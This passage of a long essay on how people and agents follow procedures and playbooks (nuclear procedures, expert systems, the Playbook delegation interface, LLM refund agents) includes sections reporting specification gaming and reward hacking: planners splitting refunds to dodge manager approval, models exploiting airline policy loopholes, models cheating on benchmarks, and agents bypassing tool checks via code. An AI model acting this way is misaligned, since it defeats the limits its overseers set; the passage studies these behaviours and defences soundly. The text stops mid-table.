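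### A computer that keeps the operator's place

Operators who use paper procedures often need several at once, and they can lose their place when switching between them or mix up pages taken out of the binder. Converse (1995), in *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, reports that problems with procedures contributed to about 69% of events at US plants. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway built COPMA-II to address such problems. It displays the current instruction next to a flow chart of the procedure, tracks the operator's position in each open procedure, and monitors selected readings automatically.

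Converse tested COPMA-II with 16 licensed operators, in eight teams of two, at a scaled-down reactor facility at North Carolina State University. Each team had about four hours of training, half on operating the facility with paper procedures and half on COPMA-II. The teams then changed the reactor's power level under normal conditions, once with paper procedures and once with COPMA-II. They also handled two simulated accidents, a small loss of coolant and a ruptured steam generator tube, using paper for one and COPMA-II for the other.

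In the accidents, teams made about half as many errors with COPMA-II as with paper, but they took longer to start a procedure. Under normal conditions, errors and the time taken to start or finish did not differ. The operators' ratings of their own mental workload showed no consistent difference. Converse considers the reduction in errors worth the delay, since errors usually matter more in an accident than a slightly later start. The operators were also still new to the system, so the delay might shrink with practice.

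The size of the improvement depends on what counts as an error, though. The study counted any departure from a predefined best sequence of steps, including leaving the sequence briefly to look ahead. Several operators commented that COPMA-II did not let them preview later steps, as they could with paper. Converse acknowledges that this may explain part of the result. If so, part of the improvement came from preventing operators from looking ahead, which the study counted as an error whether or not it did any harm.

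Roth and colleagues found that thinking about where a procedure was going could be useful. It let crews notice unproductive loops and helped some catch their own mistakes. A crew that skipped the steps that would have cut off the water supply would have scored badly on a simple count of departures from the written sequence. In Converse's study, the best sequence was known in advance, so strict adherence was a reasonable standard. Together, the two studies suggest that a system should keep the operator's place and let the operator read ahead, while making it harder to carry out a step early by accident. Neither study tested that combination.

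The same distinction applies to an agent that receives a playbook one step at a time. Hiding the later steps, as in ProcLLM, keeps the agent focused on the current task, but may also prevent it from detecting that the procedure is leading to a dead end.

### Expert systems that told technicians what to do

In the 1980s, many companies tried to put specialists' knowledge into programs, called expert systems, that less specialised people could use. These systems controlled the user's work more tightly than a binder of procedures did, because the program selected the next question as well as recording the answer.

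Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), describes a typical session with such a system. The user started it, the machine decided what data to gather, and the user supplied the data. The machine then offered a solution, sometimes with an explanation, and the user accepted or overrode it. In effect, designers were using the person to connect the machine to the world. When users rejected the advice, designers tended to blame the users. One proposal for a medical system was to let doctors enter the facts they considered important, even if the program ignored those facts.

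Woods saw a conflict between responsibility and authority in this arrangement. The user remained responsible for the outcome and could in principle overrule the machine. In practice, a user who could only accept or reject its answer might start rejecting everything, or might never dare to overrule it because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. The second response resembles the careless approvals that Tallam and Miller warn about, but it comes from fear of blame rather than too many requests.

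It is also unclear how well a person can pick out the machine's wrong answers. Woods cites studies that modelled the machine and the person as two decision makers in series, and found that the pair can do worse than the machine alone. A simple calculation shows how. Let $m$ be the share of cases that the machine gets right. The person rejects a wrong answer with probability $p$ and a right answer with probability $q$, and after any rejection solves the case alone with probability $h$. The pair then succeeds with probability

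$$m(1-q) + \big[mq + (1-m)p\big]h$$

This is better than the machine alone only if

$$(1-m)\,p\,h > m\,q\,(1-h)$$

The left side is the share of cases that the person rescues, and the right side is the share that the person spoils. With invented figures for a machine that is right 90% of the time:

| Person | Rejects wrong answers | Rejects right answers | Solves rejected cases | Pair succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
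| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | – | 90.0% |
| Moderately skilled | 50% | 10% | 50% | 88.0% |
| Skilled | 80% | 5% | 80% | 95.5% |

The moderately skilled person makes the results slightly worse, because right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones and rejecting even a few right answers does damage. At the same rejection rate, this person would have to solve at least 64% of the rejected cases to help at all. The calculation favors the person in one respect, since cases that the machine gets wrong are probably also harder for the person.

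People may also find it difficult to keep up their skills. Woods points out that people learn to diagnose faults by diagnosing them, so a system that does this work for them can remove the practice they need to judge its answers. He recommends that people use the machine's output as evidence while they work on the problem, and that the design be judged by how well the two perform together. He also cites research on human advisers in which the adviser controlled the unsatisfactory consultations, asking for specific facts, thinking about them and announcing a solution with little explanation.

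Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians using an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The technicians' assigned role was to gather data for the system by carrying out the tests and observations it specified and entering the results.

The cases often didn't go as the designers had expected. Some instructions were too vague to follow without interpretation, some machines had special conditions that the expert system didn't account for, and some problems were ones it didn't cover at all. A technician could also misread a request or enter a wrong result, and the system would then base the rest of its diagnosis on the error. Technicians who passively followed the system had trouble recovering when this happened. Those who steered it did better because they judged whether its requests made sense, used their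 own knowledge of the equipment and recovered from errors.

The passive technicians were using the system as designed, but it depended on active users and did little to help them be active. For example, a technician who suspects that an earlier entry is wrong needs to see what the system has concluded from it and be able to change the entry. Likewise, if the refund agent's manager sees only "approve refund of 140?", the manager can only answer yes or no. Including the order, the inspection result and how the agent confirmed the customer's identity gives the manager a chance to notice a false fact.

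### Playbook: a person calls the play

Playbook, an interface for controlling unmanned vehicles, reversed these roles. The person chooses the procedure and the machine works out how to perform it. The name comes from sport, where a team captain can call a play in a few words because the players already know it.

According to *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002), each unmanned aircraft then flying in Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted one person to control five or more aircraft. Nobody can steer that many with a joystick, so the operator needed to give higher-level orders and leave the details to software.

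For this to work, the person and the software need a common vocabulary. Miller and colleagues provide one with a *shared task model*, a hierarchical task network that describes what the vehicles can do. In their example, a mission can be a combat air patrol, an air attack or a ground attack. A ground attack must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing air defences in one of three approved ways: artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. Flying in begins with take-off, and the aircraft may then assemble before they fly to the objective. The choices about assembling and air defences alone allow eight outlines of a ground attack, not counting different routes.

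The model covers only the vehicles' tasks, not the person's, because the person uses it to give orders. It can break tasks down to either of two levels. One is the lowest level at which a person would want to give an order, such as "move to this position". The other is the lowest level the software has to reason about, such as a particular control setting. A returns manager reading a method library could benefit from the same separation, since it is meaningful to approve "issue the refund" but not the database updates underneath it.

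*Delegation Architectures* (Miller, 2005) describes a prototype for planning combat missions. The user chooses a play, such as "airfield denial", and must then specify a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The user can then press a "Finish Plan" button to leave the rest to the planner, or open any part of the mission and specify more of it. For example, the user might require the aircraft to fly in formation but leave the route to the planner. The menus offer only subtasks that are in the play library and currently feasible.

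The planner, called the Mission Analysis Component, tries to complete this partial plan using the task model. If no plan fits the person's instructions, as when the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel, the planner reports this rather than dropping a requirement. A second component makes small adjustments during the flight. In the simplest case, five selections were enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

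The weekend return of the 140 jacket would suit this format. If the manager has required a refund in money and nobody is available to approve it, the planner should report that the two conditions conflict. The manager could then resolve the conflict by authorising the refund or accepting store credit.

### Five ways to give an order

Miller distinguishes five kinds of delegation, which a person can combine. The table pairs them with possible orders for the refund agent.

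| The person provides | The machine's duty | Example for the shop | State of the work in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | The customer has the 140 back | Possible in principle |
| A full or partial plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | Treat this as a standard return | In Playbook prototypes |
| Prohibitions | Avoid these actions or states, or report that it can't | Never refund more than the price | Possible in principle |
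| Required steps or states | Include them, or report that it can't | Inspect the jacket before paying | In Playbook prototypes |
| Priorities | Get the best result by this measure | A wrong refund is worse than a delay | In a separate system |

Plans and goals are easy to confuse. "Fly an airfield-denial mission" is a plan, and the machine has carried it out once it has flown the mission, even if the airfield is still in use. "Put the airfield out of action" is a goal, which the machine may reach in ways that nobody had in mind. Playbook's task model contained only tasks and left their goals implicit, so Miller would have had to add explicit goals before a person could give the machine a goal as an order. The refund that ChatHTN improvised without an inspection shows the risk of such orders.

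Prohibitions would have required a change to the interface and a planner that applied them. The play library already limits the missions, so prohibitions would mainly rule out something it normally allows, such as flying through a particular valley on a given day.

The separate priority system allocated bandwidth on a military communications network. A commander wrote statements such as "requests for weather information have importance 0.2". A more specific statement could give 0.8 to weather requests that came from one source, supported a reconnaissance task and went to one division. The system compared each incoming request with the statements in order, usually from the most specific to the most general, and used the first that matched. It could also award part of the value for an imperfect result, such as slightly older information. A superior's priorities could set an upper or lower limit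 on a subordinate's, or the system could average the two.

Priorities are useful when nobody can predict the situation well enough to write a plan for it. A search procedure also uses them to choose the best of several permitted plans, so people need to approve them along with the methods.

Another choice is how freely the machine may act on an order. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, explains that Playbook had mostly used one arrangement, in which the planner worked freely within the person's constraints and then submitted its plan for approval. Sometimes it did so while already carrying the plan out. The paper proposes seven levels:

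1. *Full*: the machine acts without reporting back.
2. *Inform*: it acts and reports what it did.
3. *Override*: it acts unless the person steps in.
4. *Approval*: it waits for the person to accept its plan.
5. *Recommend*: it suggests a plan, and the person decides who will carry it out.
6. *Monitor*: it only comments on the person's own plan.
7. *None*: the person delegates nothing.

Different parts of one task can have different levels of authority. The shop might give its agent full authority to look up orders, "inform" authority for refunds up to 100, and "approval" authority for larger refunds. "Override" would suit a draft email that the system holds for ten minutes before sending, but not an immediate payment.

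However, no list of orders covers everything the person expects. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) points out that a captain who calls a long pass in American football doesn't need to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. The play relies on a "backplane" of shared, unstated rules and priorities. If the pass is impossible, a good quarterback may run with the ball instead, because everyone knows that the aim is to gain ground. Some machines also have a small backplane. For example, some aircraft return to a set point when they lose their control signal. Miller would like planners to use more of these shared rules and priorities, for example by warning the pilot that a requested play would run the fuel down to its reserve.

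### What the Playbook experiments measured

When Miller described these designs, they were proofs of concept that nobody had tested rigorously with users. The first substantial evidence came from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two equal teams of robots. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues had people supervise up to eight robots through a simple form of Playbook. Participants could call automated plays, steer individual robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

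In the first experiment, the opponent unpredictably attacked or defended. People won more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. In the second experiment, they did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control. They reported a slightly higher workload with this flexibility, presumably because deciding when to switch takes effort.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether a play could apply to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight. One plausible explanation is that a person watching eight robots has too little time to notice which one needs a different order. A computer model of the tasks also closely reproduced the changes in workload across interfaces, which suggests that designers could estimate workload before building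 an interface.

These results support combining prepared plays with a way to depart from them. They provide less evidence about search, because the experiments compared ways of giving orders and did not isolate the value of a planner that completes a partial plan. The opponents were also simulated, and losing a game had no real consequences. Two years later, a report by Perceptronics Solutions (2007) still described the body of research on human supervision of unmanned vehicles as small.

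Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021) later applied the idea to single-pilot airliners. They had 20 pilots use a Playbook interface to share tasks with an automated teammate. The pilots could call a play and then modify it together with the machine. The pilots preferred this interface for working with the teammate, and in interviews they stressed that communicating with it needs to resemble talking to a human colleague. The researchers grouped the skills such a teammate needs under communication, coordination, cooperation and cognition. In 2023, Tokadlı and Dorneich drew on this work to develop design requirements in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*. Preference is much weaker evidence than performance, though, because a pilot may like an interface that makes it easy to call a play and still fail to notice when the play is wrong.

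### Who notices that the script no longer fits

In these cases, scripts worked as long as someone could tell when they no longer fitted. The nuclear procedures guided crews through most of an emergency, and the crews' understanding of the plant kept them from shutting off the water again. The expert system was useful to technicians who could recognise a senseless request. The RoboFlag players did best when they could abandon a play and steer the robots by hand. The evidence is strongest for the nuclear crews, because the researchers could see in the recordings where the procedures stopped helping and what the crews did instead.

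To notice a misfit, people needed information from outside the script. Nuclear crews compared the procedures with diagrams and alarms, and technicians compared the machine's requests with the equipment in front of them. The Procedural Reasoning System could switch procedures in response to such information, but only under conditions that its designers had written in advance. (Whether an agent whose behaviour is learned can notice a misfit for itself is a separate question.)

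Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe decision aids as brittle because their designers can't anticipate every scenario, and call the person in the loop the typical "safety valve" for the scenarios they miss. But automation can make that person less able to help. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises the argument that a more advanced system depends more on the operator's contribution, and that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

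Training can make this worse. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) linked passive monitoring to training that teaches a fixed response to each signal, and described passive operators as less able to detect, diagnose and correct failures. Plant managers who believed that operators only need to follow the steps would choose roughly this kind of training.

The shop could have the same problem without any emergency. If the agent handles all the ordinary returns, the manager sees only the cases it escalates, and a manager hired a year later may never have processed an ordinary return. That manager would find it hard to spot a wrong inspection result or an incomplete request for approval. Handling a few ordinary returns by hand each week would help, though it would take some of the time the agent saves.

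## How search finds gaps in a set of rules

An agent can also go wrong on an ordinary return, with no emergency, while following every rule. Written rules exclude the bad outcomes that people thought of, and the planner looks for the highest-scoring plan that remains. If some of the remaining plans score well but people would object to them, a better search makes the agent more likely to choose one.

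### The score, the rules and what they leave out

Let $A_R$ be the set of plans the rules permit and $U(a)$ the score of plan $a$. The planner returns

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A_R} U(a)$$

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes what the designer really wants as

$$U^*(a) = U(a) + I(a)$$

where $I$ is the implicit part, meaning everything the designer cares about but did not write down. The planner has no access to $I$. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent has to win money on the stock market, and nothing in its goal counts against causing a crash. A plan is objectionable if $I(a)$ is very negative, and the planner will still choose it if $U(a)$ is high enough.

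Suppose that 1% of the permitted plans are objectionable and that these score higher than all the others. A simple search draws $N$ plans at random and keeps the best, a method called best-of-N sampling. It chooses an objectionable plan whenever it draws at least one, which has probability

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

The second column of the table gives this probability. The third gives it when another 1% of plans are acceptable and score even higher, so the search returns an objectionable plan only if it draws none of these.

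| Plans sampled | Objectionable plans score highest | Equally many good plans score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 23% |
| 300 | 95% | 5% |

In the third column the risk peaks at about 25%, near 70 samples, and then falls as the search starts to find the good plans. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this contest in general. The result depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among the very highest scores. If the scores of wrong answers vary widely, more sampling can make the final choice worse. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that on hard prompts, increasing the number of samples, $N$, raises the chance of selecting an unacceptable answer that the scorer rates as acceptable. A shop can therefore learn fairly little about its risk from the average quality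 of the permitted plans.

These figures assume random draws. Monte Carlo tree search, which favours plans that have scored well, would probably find a high-scoring gap sooner. A planner that tries every permitted plan will find it.

### Two refunds of 60

Suppose a customer returns a jacket that cost 120 and wants a full refund. The shop scores each plan on whether the customer gets the full amount, and subtracts points for the time taken. Refunds above 100 need a manager's approval, but the rule checks each refund separately, so the planner can check the customer's identity and issue two refunds of 60. This plan scores higher than one that waits for a manager because it takes less time.

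The rule that ties a refund to the price has the same gap, so if an item cost 60, a second refund of 60 passes. A running total repairs both rules. Here `refunded(order)` is the money already returned on the order:

```
allow refund(order, amount) only if
    identity_confirmed(order.customer)
    and (refunded(order) + amount <= 100
         or manager_approved(order, refunded(order) + amount))
    and refunded(order) + amount <= order.price
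```

But the customer can still get 120 without a manager, and the later repairs leave gaps too:

| Limit without approval | Plan that still passes | Cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for each refund | Two refunds of 60 | The shop has to keep a total |
| 100 for all refunds on an order | Refund of 100, store credit of 20 | Large store credits need a manager, so none are available at the weekend |
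| 100 for all payments on an order | 60 on this order, 60 on an older order | Customers who honestly return two items need a manager |
| 100 for all payments to a customer in a month | 100 now, 20 next month | A longer period affects even more honest customers |

The first repair has almost no downside. Later repairs catch rarer tricks and affect more honest customers, so at some point the shop would do better to accept the gap.

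Something similar happened in 2025 when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the airline tasks of the τ²-bench benchmark. The policy prohibited changes to the cheapest class of ticket. The model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the ticket to a class that allowed changes and then changed the flight. Each step complied with the written policy. Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, and its reasoning suggested that it did this to help customers in distress.

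These runs counted as failures because the benchmark's correct answer was a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented the same behaviour as evidence that the model's abilities had outgrown the benchmark. Both readings are reasonable, because the policy did not include its purpose. An airline that wanted the extra fare would be happy with the upgrade, while one that wanted cheap tickets to stay unchangeable would not.

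Gaps also occur in playbooks that people already use. *No Attack Required* (2026) tested Agent Skills files by running them and found rules that protected one operation but not an equally sensitive one in the same file. For example, a smart-home skill restricted the commands for switching devices on and off, but not a general command that reached the same interface. Agents carried out the unprotected operations without asking for confirmation, and they needed no search to find the gap. When a language model reviewed the files, it often missed such gaps.

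### The nearest option left open

Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this sequence of repairs is predictable, with each patch appearing to work until the system gains new options. Suppose an optimiser's best option is $X$, and people add a penalty or ban that covers $X$. The next-best option is often some $X'$ that closely resembles $X$ but falls just outside it, because options similar to $X$ usually score well for the same reasons. In the article's example, designers tell an AI to make people happy and then forbid it to administer heroin. The AI is likely to find another drug or trick with much the same effect.

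The argument has three assumptions:

- The system searches for whatever meets its criterion, so blocking one route doesn't remove its reason to look for another.
- The domain is so rich that people can't list all the relevant neighbours of $X$.
- The system's criterion does not fully capture what people value.

In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role. Chess is too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep correcting how it scores positions. The refund agent is somewhere in between. A computer can check all its short sequences of tool names, but the amounts, orders and dates multiply the possibilities, and a customer's messages can contain anything.

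Yudkowsky also argues that a few examples would not stop the cycle, because even a simple-seeming word such as "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of substances, and the set of outcomes that people would call bad is also very complicated. Language models have weakened this part of the argument. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited faults in scoring code while showing that they could tell users did not want this, and that they disavowed the strategy when asked. A current model would very likely recognise two refunds of 60 as a way around the limit. That judgement helps only if it affects which plan the system chooses, and a planner that maximises the shop's score does not use it.

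Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental test of repeated patching in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two were based on real regulations, without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies under instructions that never mentioned loopholes. A simulator scored the strategies, and training rewarded the ones that scored well. Whenever a strategy exploited a gap, the system added a rule against it and continued.

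The trained model's strategies matched 61% of the historical amendments. An untrained copy that made the same number of attempts in a single pass, without any patches, matched 54%, so much of the effect came from sampling alone. On the 40 invented rule systems, training gave no consistent advantage over the other search methods.

In five of the real systems, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. New loopholes kept appearing throughout, and later strategies often reused an old mechanism, adapted to the wording of the patch, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. But the highest scores mostly came early, so patching may have made the gaps less valuable without eliminating them, which would be a real gain for a shop.

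Many of the patches were also poor. A language model wrote them, and they often restricted the visible way of scoring points without changing the underlying mechanism. A careful human drafter might do better. The simulator and the judge were also language models, although the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled comparisons.

### How often models meet the letter and miss the purpose

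Researchers call this behaviour *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* when the agent exploits the measure of its success. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested it in eight settings. A customer-service agent could get better ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. A sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale, and an agent with a missing task description could invent an answer in the right format. All the leading models they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so the most and two Claude models the least.

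They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Longer reasoning resembles a longer search in some ways, so this modestly supports the sampling argument.

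*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer jobs with tools. Each job could be done honestly, but it also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or reading an answer from a file outside the task. The rate of shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks took more shortcuts on harder versions, so an agent that follows the rules on easy returns may still break them on difficult ones.

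The newest models still differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan published a benchmark of 25 scenarios in late 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan points out that even low rates add up because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 4.1%, an agent would cheat about four times in 100 opportunities, though real opportunities may be less tempting than those in a test.

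It isn't always clear what counts as gaming. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability", with a chess engine available on the computer. The model used the engine in all 20 runs. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five runs, and lost. Some measured gaming may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. But vague instructions don't explain METR's cases, where models knew that users would object.

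### Remedies and their costs

In his article, Yudkowsky recommends letting an AI act only within a set of approved strategies, instead of banning bad ones from a growing set of possibilities. The refund library does this, and none of its plans contains two payments. A list of approved tools would not be enough, because the refund tool would be on it. The shop has to approve whole procedures and specify how the agent sets the amount. Removing options can work well. In Thaman's results, closing off the shortcuts cut the average rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. In an office, this restriction usually does more harm because it also rules out useful plans.

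**Limit the search.** In the first example, sampling 10 plans instead of 300 reduces the risk from 95% to 10%. But if the best acceptable plans are equally rare, the shorter search misses those 90% of the time. Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful version, *quantilization*. It starts from a distribution $D$ of actions that people trust, such as how staff have handled past returns, ranks those actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The chance of choosing action $a$ is then at most

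$$\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If staff split one refund in 1,000 and $q = 0.1$, the agent splits at most one in 100. Carey also bounds the loss. If the implicit part $I$ can never be positive, and the trusted behaviour loses an average of at most $k$ on it, the quantilizer loses at most $k/q$.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random choice is probably safe, while a hard search for the highest score might find only bad apples. The protection depends on how rare bad plans are in $D$. If 1% of the plans in $D$ are objectionable and score highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks one of them 10% of the time, about as often as a best-of-10 search. So the shop needs a record of past behaviour in which bad plans are much rarer than 1%, and it may not have one.

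In Carey's experiments on three simulated control tasks, quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents that maximised the stated score, and those agents gamed the score in all three tasks. Quantilizers did clearly better than imitation of the human demonstrations in one task, though only at the strictest setting, and somewhat worse in the other two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limits on optimisation will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to *myopic* training, which gives a model no reward for results beyond a short horizon and relies on approval of each step instead. That removes the incentive to learn many-step tricks, but the approver has to judge whether a step will turn out to be useful.

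**The planner can penalise side effects** by subtracting points for changes the task did not require. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), studies a penalty based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. This suits large disruptions better than the shop's problem. Two refunds of 60 leave the bank account as one approved refund of 120 would, so a penalty on the money paid out would discourage both equally. Heavier penalties also may not help if they don't target the way a loophole works. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their rule systems by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones.

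Developers often keep a model close to known behaviour by training it with a penalty that grows as its choices diverge from those of a reference model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that such a penalty could stop a model from exploiting a flawed scorer, but it had to be 20 times as strong as the penalty that was enough when training cautiously combined ratings from several scorers. The stronger penalty substantially reduced performance. A similar penalty made little difference in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Past behaviour can also exploit the same gap, since human staff split refunds too.

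Stating a policy's purpose can help close its gaps. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the airline loopholes once the policy explained that it was meant to prevent booking changes by any route. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got weaker results when they told models not to use a particular trick. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but persisted in others, and in real use nobody would know every trick to name. The shop could write, "No combination of payments for one return may exceed 100 without approval." This is easy to add, but a planner can't enforce it until someone defines which payments belong to one return. Asking a model to judge its own plan is unreliable, at least for smaller models. The one that Liu and colleagues trained recognised only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative.

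A shop can also run the search against its own rules before approving them. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this for regulations, with experts checking the results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that directs coding agents to look for exploitable flaws in benchmarks. For the refund playbook, the shop could change the planner's goal to paying out as much as possible without involving a manager, and have a person read the highest-scoring plans. The search would find the two refunds of 60 almost at once, but it would find a refund split between this order and an older one only if the world model included the customer's other orders.

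## Where the comparison with earlier systems fails for learned agents

Searching for gaps tests a playbook's rules, but the playbook also depends on the person or machine that carries it out. The designers of planners, emergency procedures and the Playbook interface could assume five things about the machines and operators that followed their scripts. All five assumptions are weaker when an agent's behaviour comes from training. A designer can restore some of them with trade-offs, and others only in part.

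### The executor can do only what the library names

SHOP outputs only plans built from the actions in its library. Each action name stands for one fixed routine, so the list of names covers everything the machine can do.

An LLM agent that can write code breaks this link. "Run a script" is a single entry in the list, but the script can do anything the agent's account is permitted to do. Suppose the shop lets its agent run short programs to add up a customer's past orders. If the same computer holds the password for the payment system, a program could use it to issue a refund without calling the refund tool, and a check attached to that tool would never run. ProcLLM has the same weakness because it lets the model write any code at every step.

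Giving an agent proper tools doesn't ensure that it uses them. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested agents on a software task and connected some of them to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside systems. Only six of 21 runs used those tools exclusively. An agent may also choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tests for this by offering several tools that can all do the job, then making the first call to each ordinary one fail with a temporary error. In the shop, the refund tool might time out while a tool that can edit any record still works. A check that permits both tools would not stop the agent from switching to the more powerful one.

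The obvious repair is to take away the code tool and leave only narrow ones with typed arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, measured how much this can cost. They ran 729 tasks on three business platforms. One agent had a published catalogue of tools for each platform. Another had a terminal, where it could write code and call the platform's programming interface (API) directly. These are the success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

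| Platform | Tools in the catalogue | With the catalogue | With a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (office services) | 83 | 14.2% | 78.5% |
| GitLab (software development) | 81 | 48.9% | 79.8% |
| ERPNext (business records) | 7 | 62.8% | 73.9% |
| All tasks | | 37.1% | 77.5% |

Three other models had similar overall gaps of 35 to 40 points. Many tasks needed something that no tool in the catalogue could do. In one, the agent had to order an iPad. It found the item but had no tool for placing the order, so it opened a support ticket. The benchmark counted this as a failure, though in a real shop it might be a proper escalation. The smallest catalogue did best because its seven tools could create, read, change or delete any kind of record. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the catalogue with one general tool for API calls, most of the gap closed.

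A shop would probably lose less, because it would write its tools for the procedures it has approved, whereas Bechard and colleagues deliberately used ready-made catalogues without adapting them. Most of the shop's loss would come from requests that nobody foresaw. A general API tool brings back most of the original problem, since it can reach nearly everything the platform offers. However, API requests have a regular form, so code can check them more easily than whole programs.

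In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They recommend designs that give up some generality. In the strictest design, the model only translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the result, so text in the result can't lead it to take another action.

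The best answer to this trade-off is to let the agent write code but restrict the language. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes programs in a safe subset of Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. Access to a folder, a website or a command is a value in the program, called a *capability*. Each function's type records which capabilities the function can use, and the compiler rejects any program that uses one it was not given. Secret data comes in a wrapper. The agent can apply a function to the wrapped data only if that function holds no capabilities, so the function cannot save the secret or send it anywhere. The function's result also stays in the wrapper.

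Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, most of them ordinary tasks with planted instructions to leak secrets. Neither model leaked any secrets with the wrapper. Without it, in the 11 trials where the user openly or deceptively asked for secrets, MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2. Writing typed programs did little harm to ordinary work. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher on τ²-bench than with normal tool calls, and one model scored 1.6 points lower on a set of software repairs.

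The compiler prevents unauthorised access but not mistakes, so it would allow a refund of the wrong amount. It also cannot control outside programs that the agent may start. A simpler method narrows an agent's permissions for each task. *SkillScope* (2026) did this for Agent Skills and cut actions with excess privileges in Claude Code from 279 to 34, while agents still completed all 249 legitimate test tasks. Deleting the risky parts of the skills harmed ordinary work much more. Some excess remained because agents overlooked a restriction in the surrounding text, which a compiler would not do.

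### The effects of each step are known

The delivery problems that SHOP solved fully specified what each action does. Reactor designers can use physics and plant diagrams to predict what most valves will do. Office software is harder to predict because companies add their own rules, and those rules interact.

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, built a test of this problem on ServiceNow, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows running in the background. In their main example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for it. The assignment brings the employee's total above three items, so a workflow lowers the clearance by one level. Another workflow then removes equipment the employee is no longer cleared to hold. The agent receives only a message that its call succeeded. In another example, a single update produced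 88 logged changes in four tables.

Gupta and colleagues gave agents 50 tasks averaging 13 steps. In one condition, the agents saw only the replies from their tools. In the other, they also saw a log of every database change. A "clean" run is one that completed the task without breaking a constraint.

| Model | Completed, replies only | Clean, replies only | Completed, with log | Clean, with log |
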